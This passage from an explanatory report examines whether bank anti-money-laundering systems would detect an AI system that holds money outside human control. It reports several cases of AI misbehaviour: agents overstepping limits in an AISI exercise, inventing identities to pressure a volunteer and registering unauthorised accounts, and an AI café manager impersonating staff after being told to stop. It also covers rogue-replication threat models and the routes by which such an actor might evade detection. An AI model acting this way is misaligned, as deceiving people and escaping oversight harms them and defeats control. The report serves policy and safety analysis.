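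These cases show that a report can protect a bank legally without interrupting its business with the suspect, but not how common this is. The leaked reports were less than 0.02 percent of those that firms filed between 2011 and 2017. Congressional investigators had gathered some of them while looking into Russian interference in the 2016 election, and FinCEN had supplied others at law enforcement's request. Reports on large, politically connected cases were therefore far more likely to be leaked than reports on people like Pike.

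The $2 trillion is also a poor measure of criminal money, because the reports record suspicions and don't establish guilt. One JPMorgan report covered more than $335 billion, about a sixth of the total, in wire transfers by a single precious metals trader over more than a decade, according to BuzzFeed News' *The FinCEN Files By The (Very Big) Numbers*.

The Miami Herald described the 166-day delay as the time banks waited after spotting a suspicious transaction, but ICIJ measured it from the transaction itself. A bank that discovered a pattern in old payments after five months and filed a week later would have met its deadline. Still, some banks filed only after news stories or court cases had made the customer notorious, which suggests that their monitoring had missed the activity or that nobody had acted on it.

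Many of the banks were also handling payments for other banks' customers, and in half of the leaked reports they lacked information about at least one party. ICIJ counted more than 680 reports in which an institution had asked for more details, and over 160 occasions when another bank did not answer. A bank handling a payment for another bank's customer cannot close that customer's account, but it can refuse the payment or stop dealing with the other bank.

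Sometimes the authorities want the money to keep moving. Police may ask a bank to leave an account open so they can see who else uses it, and the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 protects American banks that follow such a request. If Pike's bank had closed her account on the first day, investigators might never have learned where her recruiters wanted the money sent.

### Closing the account

A bank can close a customer's account without a conviction or even a call from the police. British firms closed about 230,000 suspected mule accounts in 2025, up from 185,000 in 2023, according to Clare and Clifford. That is more than 100 closures for each of the 2,048 court orders that followed consent requests in 2024–25. Most people whom a British bank suspects of moving criminal money are much more likely to lose their account than to be subject to a court order.

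Closing an account is a quick way to stop further payments through it. It is less effective against the people who organise the crime, who can recruit another mule or move to a bank with laxer controls. Closures rose by 24 percent in two years, but it is unclear whether banks caught a larger share of mules or criminals used more of them. Unless police freeze the balance, the bank usually has to pay it out, possibly to a criminal who now knows that the account attracted attention.

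An account closure can hurt an innocent customer more than an unread report. Pike would have nowhere to receive her wages, and her rent payment might fail. Nobody publishes a count of mistaken closures, but even a 5 percent error rate would mean that 11,500 customers in Britain unfairly lost their accounts in one year.

Temporary blocks harm innocent people too. When the Law Commission audited British consent requests, about one in seven did not meet the legal test for suspicion. At that rate, more than 8,000 requests a year would fail the test today, although the higher thresholds may since have removed many of the weakest ones.

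Banks have little financial reason to keep a small customer whose activity looks suspicious. Suppose Pike's account earns her bank $100 a year in profit. At the Bank Policy Institute's estimate of 21.41 hours per report and an assumed $60 an hour, one more investigation would cost about $1,285, or nearly 13 years of that profit. Closing the account would be cheaper, even if the bank thought she was probably innocent. A bank has more financial reason to be patient with a company that pays millions in fees, which may help to explain why the banks in the FinCEN Files kept some of their most suspicious clients.

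A bank can also restrict an account without closing it. If Pike's bank had blocked her transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges after the first alert, she could still have received her wages and paid her rent while the investigator checked her story.

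## Whether the system would flag an AI-controlled actor

Joan Pike's bank assumed that the man she met online was a person. If he had been an AI system that wrote the messages and supplied the wallet address, the bank would have seen the same nine payments. An AI-controlled actor is an AI system that holds or directs money for its own ends, without the knowledge or against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Whether anyone would notice one depends mainly on how it got the money and whose name is on the account.

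### Why an AI system might need money

The person or company that launches an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) normally pays for the computers it runs on and can stop it by closing the account. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could keep running after that if it had its own income. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described this danger in 2024 as "rogue replication". In this scenario, an agent outside human control would earn or steal money, rent computers with it and run more copies of itself, which would then do the same.

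Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the financial condition for this as

*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*

where *E*[*R*] is the agent's expected revenue over some period and *C* is the cost of running the model, its tools and its servers, plus transaction fees and failed attempts. To last, the agent must also start new copies faster than other people shut the old ones down. Freezing its money makes both harder, because a copy that can't pay for a server doesn't start.

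An AI-controlled actor might need to move only small sums. Qu and colleagues mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, so running one copy continuously would cost roughly $730 a month. That is less than many people pay in rent, and it would not stand out to a bank. Running a thousand copies would cost about $8.8 million a year, which a bank would be much more likely to notice.

*Landmark new METR report*, from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that covers AI risk, gives a simple motive for a model to seek money that nobody asked it to get. Developers train models to solve hard problems by whatever means they can find, and METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. An agent that is short of computing power might treat money as another means of solving its problem, though cheating on a test is very different from running a hidden business for months. Qu and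 colleagues consider a more ordinary route, in which a developer tells an agent to survive and earn money, and then loses interest or loses control of it.

An AI system might also get computing power without paying. It could run unauthorised copies on its developer's machines, the possibility that METR's report examines, or steal capacity elsewhere. In tests described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), models that anyone can download broke into vulnerable servers and copied themselves there, and one succeeded in a third of its attempts. Neither route involves a payment that a bank could report, so even perfect financial monitoring would cover only part of the threat.

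### What models can already do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built RepliBench, a set of tests that measure the skills an AI would need to replicate itself. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial firms run on new customers and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60 percent, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

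The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves and keeping their access. The tests were simplified versions of the real tasks. AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, where they would have to complete every step unnoticed. A model with a 60 percent chance of success at each of four steps would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. AISI had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted.

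AI agents have become much better at earning money since then. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Qu and colleagues had cited the 2.5 percent figure in April as evidence that agents could not yet support themselves, but that figure is now out of date.

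An agent's profit depends on what each project pays and what each attempt costs, as well as on its success rate. Suppose a project pays $500 and each attempt costs $50. An agent that succeeds 2.5 percent of the time loses an average of $37.50 per attempt, while one that succeeds 15.8 percent of the time makes an average of $29. The agent also has to find clients, satisfy them and collect the money, and the index doesn't measure any of these.

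Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that lets AI agents run small businesses, offers a more realistic test. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that an AI-run vending machine at Anthropic's office was doing so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring". The company's Stockholm café, managed by an AI nicknamed Mona, has done less well. It had taken more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April, but less than $5,000 of its original budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. These businesses also attract customers because an AI runs them, an advantage that an AI in hiding would not have.

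There is less public evidence about opening accounts. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to press a volunteer into approving malicious code, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The volunteer refused. AISI had switched off some safeguards and isn't sure whether the agents understood that their targets were real. OpenAI adds that one of its models registered accounts with outside internet services during the same exercise. None of the accounts was with a bank, and banks check new customers far more thoroughly than code-sharing websites do.

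### What the rules and forms cover

Section 330 of Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act, the EU directive and the American rule for banks don't list control by an AI system as a ground for suspicion. A bank that discovered an AI behind an account would have to base any report on an existing ground, such as criminal money or a transaction with no reasonable explanation.

In Britain, section 330 applies when somebody suspects that a *person* is laundering money, and Qu and colleagues point out that legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor. A British bank would therefore need to suspect a human or a company behind the payments. The American rule is about transactions, so an American bank could report a strange payment without deciding who or what had ordered it.

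The closest thing to an AI category on an American report is the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD", which marks suspected fraud using deepfakes, realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. FinCEN (2024) introduced the term in an alert after banks began to report more suspected deepfakes in 2023. Criminals had used AI to forge identity documents, opened accounts with them and laundered the proceeds of other frauds. FinCEN asks any bank that suspects such a scheme to include the term in field 2 of the report (the bank's note to FinCEN) and in the written explanation.

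The alert also lists signs that should prompt a closer look:

- a photograph that doesn't fit the customer's stated age, or identity documents that contradict each other;
- a customer who avoids a live video check or keeps reporting technical problems during one;
- rapid transactions on a new account, or withdrawals straight after each deposit;
- apparent coordination among several similar accounts.

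FinCEN warns that no single sign proves fraud. American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise* notes that some of the signs apply to fraud in general. Pike's account would match one or two of them. Banks have often found the forgeries by rechecking the documents used to open an account, so an account that passes its first check can still fail a later one.

Several of these signs could expose an AI system with a forged passport. But FinCEN wrote the alert about criminals who use AI as a tool, and used an official definition of AI as a system that works towards "human-defined objectives". A bank that suspected no human was in charge could still use the label, but officials searching for it would expect an ordinary fraudster.

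### Stolen money

If an AI system steals money or obtains it by fraud, the law treats the payments like any other criminal proceeds. The bank would see the usual signs of fraud, such as payments from strangers, money that leaves within hours and perhaps a recall request from another bank. Victims' complaints would start the FBI's fast process for freezing accounts. An AI-controlled actor is most likely to be caught in this case, even if nobody knows that an AI is involved.

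Qu and colleagues think that even an agent launched for harmless work could drift into crime if crime paid better. They expect good alignment training to make this less likely but not to rule it out. Speed and scale might then be a problem, because an AI system could hold hundreds of conversations like the one with Pike at once. Each conversation would produce another victim who might call the police, but also another mule for the police to find.

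The investigation could go wrong later, when the Arizona detective follows the wallet address to find whoever recruited Pike. If the trail ends at a rented server, there may be nobody to arrest, and the detective may spend months looking for a gang that doesn't exist. Freezing the wallet would protect the remaining money, but copies of the AI system might keep running elsewhere.

### Honest work under a false name

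Suppose an AI agent earns $2,000 a month translating technical manuals and is paid into an account opened under an invented name with a forged passport. The clients are happy with the translations, so they have no reason to complain. The bank sees regular payments from real companies and a monthly bill for cloud computing, as it does with many freelance programmers, so its best chance of noticing anything wrong is to spot that the passport is forged.

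If the bank discovers the forgery, an American compliance officer could easily conclude that the account has no reasonable explanation and report it, at least once the transactions reach the $5,000 threshold. The case is less clear in Britain, where using a forged passport is a crime but the duty to report concerns money laundering. A lawyer would ask whether the translation fees are the proceeds of a crime. One could argue that they are, since Reyes's clients paid only because they were deceived about whom they had hired, or that they aren't, since the clients got exactly what they paid for. The EU directive raises the same question. Most banks would probably report the account anyway, for the defensive reasons that Takáts described.

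Reyes could also be a real person whose identity the system has used without permission. The details would then match genuine records, which weakens the passport check, but the real Reyes may complain when he gets a tax demand for work he never did. Mona, the AI café manager, did something similar on a small scale, though nobody lost money. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona emailed Stockholm's alcohol licensing department under an employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. Andon Labs told the agent to stop, but it did the same thing again under another colleague's name.

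### A willing person or company

The scheme is hardest to detect when Daniel Reyes is a real person who willingly lets the system use his account in return for a tenth of its income. He might know that his client is an AI, or believe he is helping a foreign business. His passport and the invoices are genuine, and he can appear on a video call. Even the abolished American register of company owners would have listed only Reyes as the owner of any company he set up.

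On these facts, neither the work nor the payments would give a bank legal grounds for suspicion, because people are free to sell translations made by software, and thousands do. If Reyes lied about who controlled the account, the bank might close it and perhaps report him. Otherwise, the law would become relevant only if the money came from a crime or the arrangement broke some other rule.

A company can openly give an AI agent a great deal of financial control. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in the name of an AI shopkeeper at Andon Labs, lists a bank account and purchasing tools among the things the agent can access. Andon Labs employs the human staff and can revoke the agent's access. The important difference between Andon Labs and Reyes is whether a responsible person can and would stop the agent, and a bank statement doesn't show that.

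Compliance rules also don't make clear whom the bank should check. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, points out that identity and anti-money-laundering rules assume human account holders, and asks whether the customer is the person who launched the agent or the company that supplied the model. If a willing intermediary is involved, the customer could be someone other than either of these.

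### Would anyone notice?

An AI-controlled actor trying to grow would give banks many chances to notice it. If it ran a thousand copies costing $8.8 million a year and spread the payments across 20 accounts, each account would handle an average of about $36,500 a month. New accounts with that turnover would attract attention under many existing rules, and a bank could connect accounts controlled from the same devices. Each account would also require an identity check. Even if each check had only a one-in-five chance of catching a forged document, and the checks were independent, the chance of all 20 forgeries passing would be about 1 percent.

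The AISI incident somewhat supports this optimism. AISI had no monitor designed to catch agents misbehaving in that exercise, but its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour. General checks for odd behaviour can therefore catch something nobody had planned for, though in this case the behaviour had begun three days earlier. An agent had also left behind accounts that later agents found and reused, and links of this kind between accounts help investigators once an investigation has begun.

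Banks, however, mostly look for crimes that people are known to commit. FinCEN studies past reports to tell them what to watch for. Its September 2026 analysis of cryptocurrency fraud dealt with scam centres (Amir, *US Treasury wants banks to be better at filing cyber scam reports*, 2026). Another analysis, covering $4.9 billion, was about human smuggling, and money services businesses had filed nearly all the reports behind it (PYMNTS, *Banks Find the Big Money in FinCEN’s $4.9 Billion Smuggling Data*, 2026). These priorities are sensible, since both crimes already hurt large numbers of people, but they give a bank little help with Reyes's translation business.

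Learned models have the same limitation. OCBC trained its software on hundreds of known mules, and no bank has a comparable collection of confirmed AI-controlled accounts. The software might still catch an AI that moved stolen money the way mules do, but it would be unlikely to give a high score to an account with steady customers and no victims.

Legitimate AI payments are also changing what normal activity looks like. Meow Technologies launched a banking platform for AI agents in April 2026. The company says an agent given a single instruction can apply for a business account, complete the identity checks, issue cards and send wires, the Miami Herald reported. AISI examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services and found that a growing share of new ones let the system carry out transactions instead of just reading data.

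A few years ago, a bank might have asked questions if it noticed software running a small customer's account, but this would be a weak warning sign if many customers used authorised agents. If 100,000 customers of one bank use them and ten other accounts belong to AI systems outside anyone's control, a test that perfectly identified AI-run accounts would flag them all, and only about one flagged account in 10,000 would belong to an uncontrolled system. To tell the two groups apart, the bank would need to know whether somebody had authorised the agent.

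It can be hard to establish even whether a user approved a purchase. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway. The retailer's records show an order through the user's account, and the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy. If the parties can't easily settle whether the user approved the order, a bank will struggle to tell an agent's mistake from an early sign of a more serious problem.

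### The odds of stopping one account

A report stops an AI-controlled account only if four things happen. The bank's software must raise an alert, the bank must report it, an official must review the report, and somebody must act before the money has gone. Suppose the chances of these steps are 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of stopping one account is then

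0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent.

If the AI system uses 20 accounts and the authorities have an independent 0.6 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that they stop at least one is 1 − 0.994²⁰, or about 11 percent.

These inputs are invented, and some may be too high. The large American banks that the Bank Policy Institute surveyed filed reports on only about one alert in 25. Using 0.04 instead of 0.4 lowers the result for 20 accounts to about 1 percent. But most alerts concern innocent customers, and an alert about an account with a forged passport should lead to a report more often than the average alert does.

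The assumption of independence matters just as much. The bank's software may miss all the accounts run by one system for the same reason, or reports on them may sit in the same unread queue. If officials review either all of the group's reports or none, the chance of stopping at least one of the 20 accounts drops to 7 percent. If the software also recognises either all of the accounts or none, the chance drops to 5 percent. If all 20 succeed or fail together at every step, the chance is the same as for a single account.

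| Situation | One account | At least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, independent accounts | 0.6% | 11% |
| Officials review all the group's reports or none | 0.6% | 7% |
| The software also recognises all the accounts or none | 0.6% | 5% |
| All 20 succeed or fail together at every step | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Officials review every report | 6% | 71% |
| An AI company's tip identifies one account | 30% for that account | 38% |
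| The bank closes 30% of the accounts that trigger an alert | 15% closed | 96% |

Links between accounts can also help the authorities. Suppose that a shared device, name or wallet address lets an investigator who stops one account find and stop the other 19. The chance of stopping at least one account is still 11 percent, but the average number stopped rises from 0.12 to about 2.3.

Review is the step with the most room for improvement. Raising the chance of an alert from 0.5 to 1 would only double the overall probability, while reviewing every report would multiply it by ten. Better detection software at a bank would therefore help little here if no one reads the extra reports.

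A tip from an AI company could bypass the first three steps. If the company identifies an account to the police and they investigate at once, then in the example they have a 30 percent chance of acting in time. But the company may never notice the account. If it has a 20 percent chance of noticing, the overall chance that the police act in time is about 6.5 percent, still more than ten times the original figure.

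A bank can close an account without waiting for an official to read a report. With the figures in the table, a bank would almost certainly close at least one of the 20 accounts, but on average it would close only three, and the other 17 would keep working. Unless someone reviews the report, nobody outside the bank learns that the closed accounts were unusual.

The chain applies best to stolen money. When a willing person moves lawful earnings, officials may read the report, find no crime and have no power to freeze anything. The chance that the last step succeeds is then close to zero, however good the software and diligent the reviewer. Closing the account may be all the financial system can do.

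### Identifiers, labels and tips

Several writers propose that banks check AI agents as they check customers, an idea called "Know Your Agent". In the version in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a firm would establish who operates an agent, which legal person stands behind it, which accounts it may use and how much it may spend. The firm would also keep evidence linking each payment to an instruction and have a way to withdraw the agent's authority. *SoK* suggests that whoever launches an agent should first pass an identity check, and that the platform's operator should monitor its agents for laundering. The US standards agency, NIST, published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026, which *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites.

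An identifier is useful to a bank mainly if it leads to someone who can answer questions. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents issue their own identities, with no human sponsor, and build up a reputation over time. A bank could use such an identity to recognise a returning agent, but not to find anyone to question, fine or arrest, so for this purpose the proposal would make matters worse.

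Even a well-designed identifier would leave gaps. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that commercial credentials for agents give the other party to a deal evidence of who the agent is and what it can technically access. The contract still has to settle how much authority the agent has and who pays if it exceeds that authority. An AI system with a forged passport would also avoid the identifier by posing as a human. Identifiers would help indirectly, because once legitimate agents carry them, automated activity without one would look suspicious again. But they would not stop a company from registering its agent properly and then letting it do as it likes.

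A dedicated label for reports would be easy to create, since FinCEN already has the deepfake label as a model. If it raised the chance of review from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance of stopping one account in the example would rise to 3 percent, and the chance of stopping at least one of 20 to about 46 percent. That would require someone at FinCEN or the FBI to search for the label regularly. Banks would also need a test they can apply. "An AI may control this account" will soon describe many honest businesses. A better test might be whether the bank can find anyone who can explain the payments and stop them. This would also catch some badly run companies, but banks have reason to worry about those anyway.

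AI companies could give FIUs information that no bank has. The company that runs a model may see the agent forge the passport, while the bank sees only a customer named Reyes. In Britain, an AI company could already file a report, because anyone may. In the United States, the main law on sharing suspicions covers financial institutions. Carole House's proposal to protect other companies that share information could cover AI developers if Congress wrote it broadly enough. AISI's handling of its own incident shows how such sharing might work. It notified GitHub, the code-sharing website, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted.

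An AI company that notices such behaviour can also cut off the agent, which is more direct than calling the police. Its tip would matter most for money that has already moved, or for copies running elsewhere. If the agent runs on a model that anyone can download, there may be no company watching. AISI estimated in 2025 that such models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If AI companies sent tips routinely, they would also pass on information about customers who have done nothing wrong, and Nicholas Anthony's objections to bank reporting would apply to these tips at least as strongly.

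Qu and colleagues would look beyond banks to the companies that sell computing power. They suggest watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases and requiring proof that a human is involved in sensitive transactions. A cloud provider might notice one customer starting hundreds of copies of the same program, even if the money was legal and the name on the account was real. Many honest software companies do the same thing, so the provider would face false alarms too.

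Qu and colleagues also consider giving self-supporting agents a limited legal status, so that a court could freeze an agent's funds or order it to carry insurance. This might let the authorities act against Reyes's translation income without first proving a crime. The status could also let developers shift blame to the agent, so Qu and colleagues would keep the people who launch or profit from an agent liable for the harm it does.
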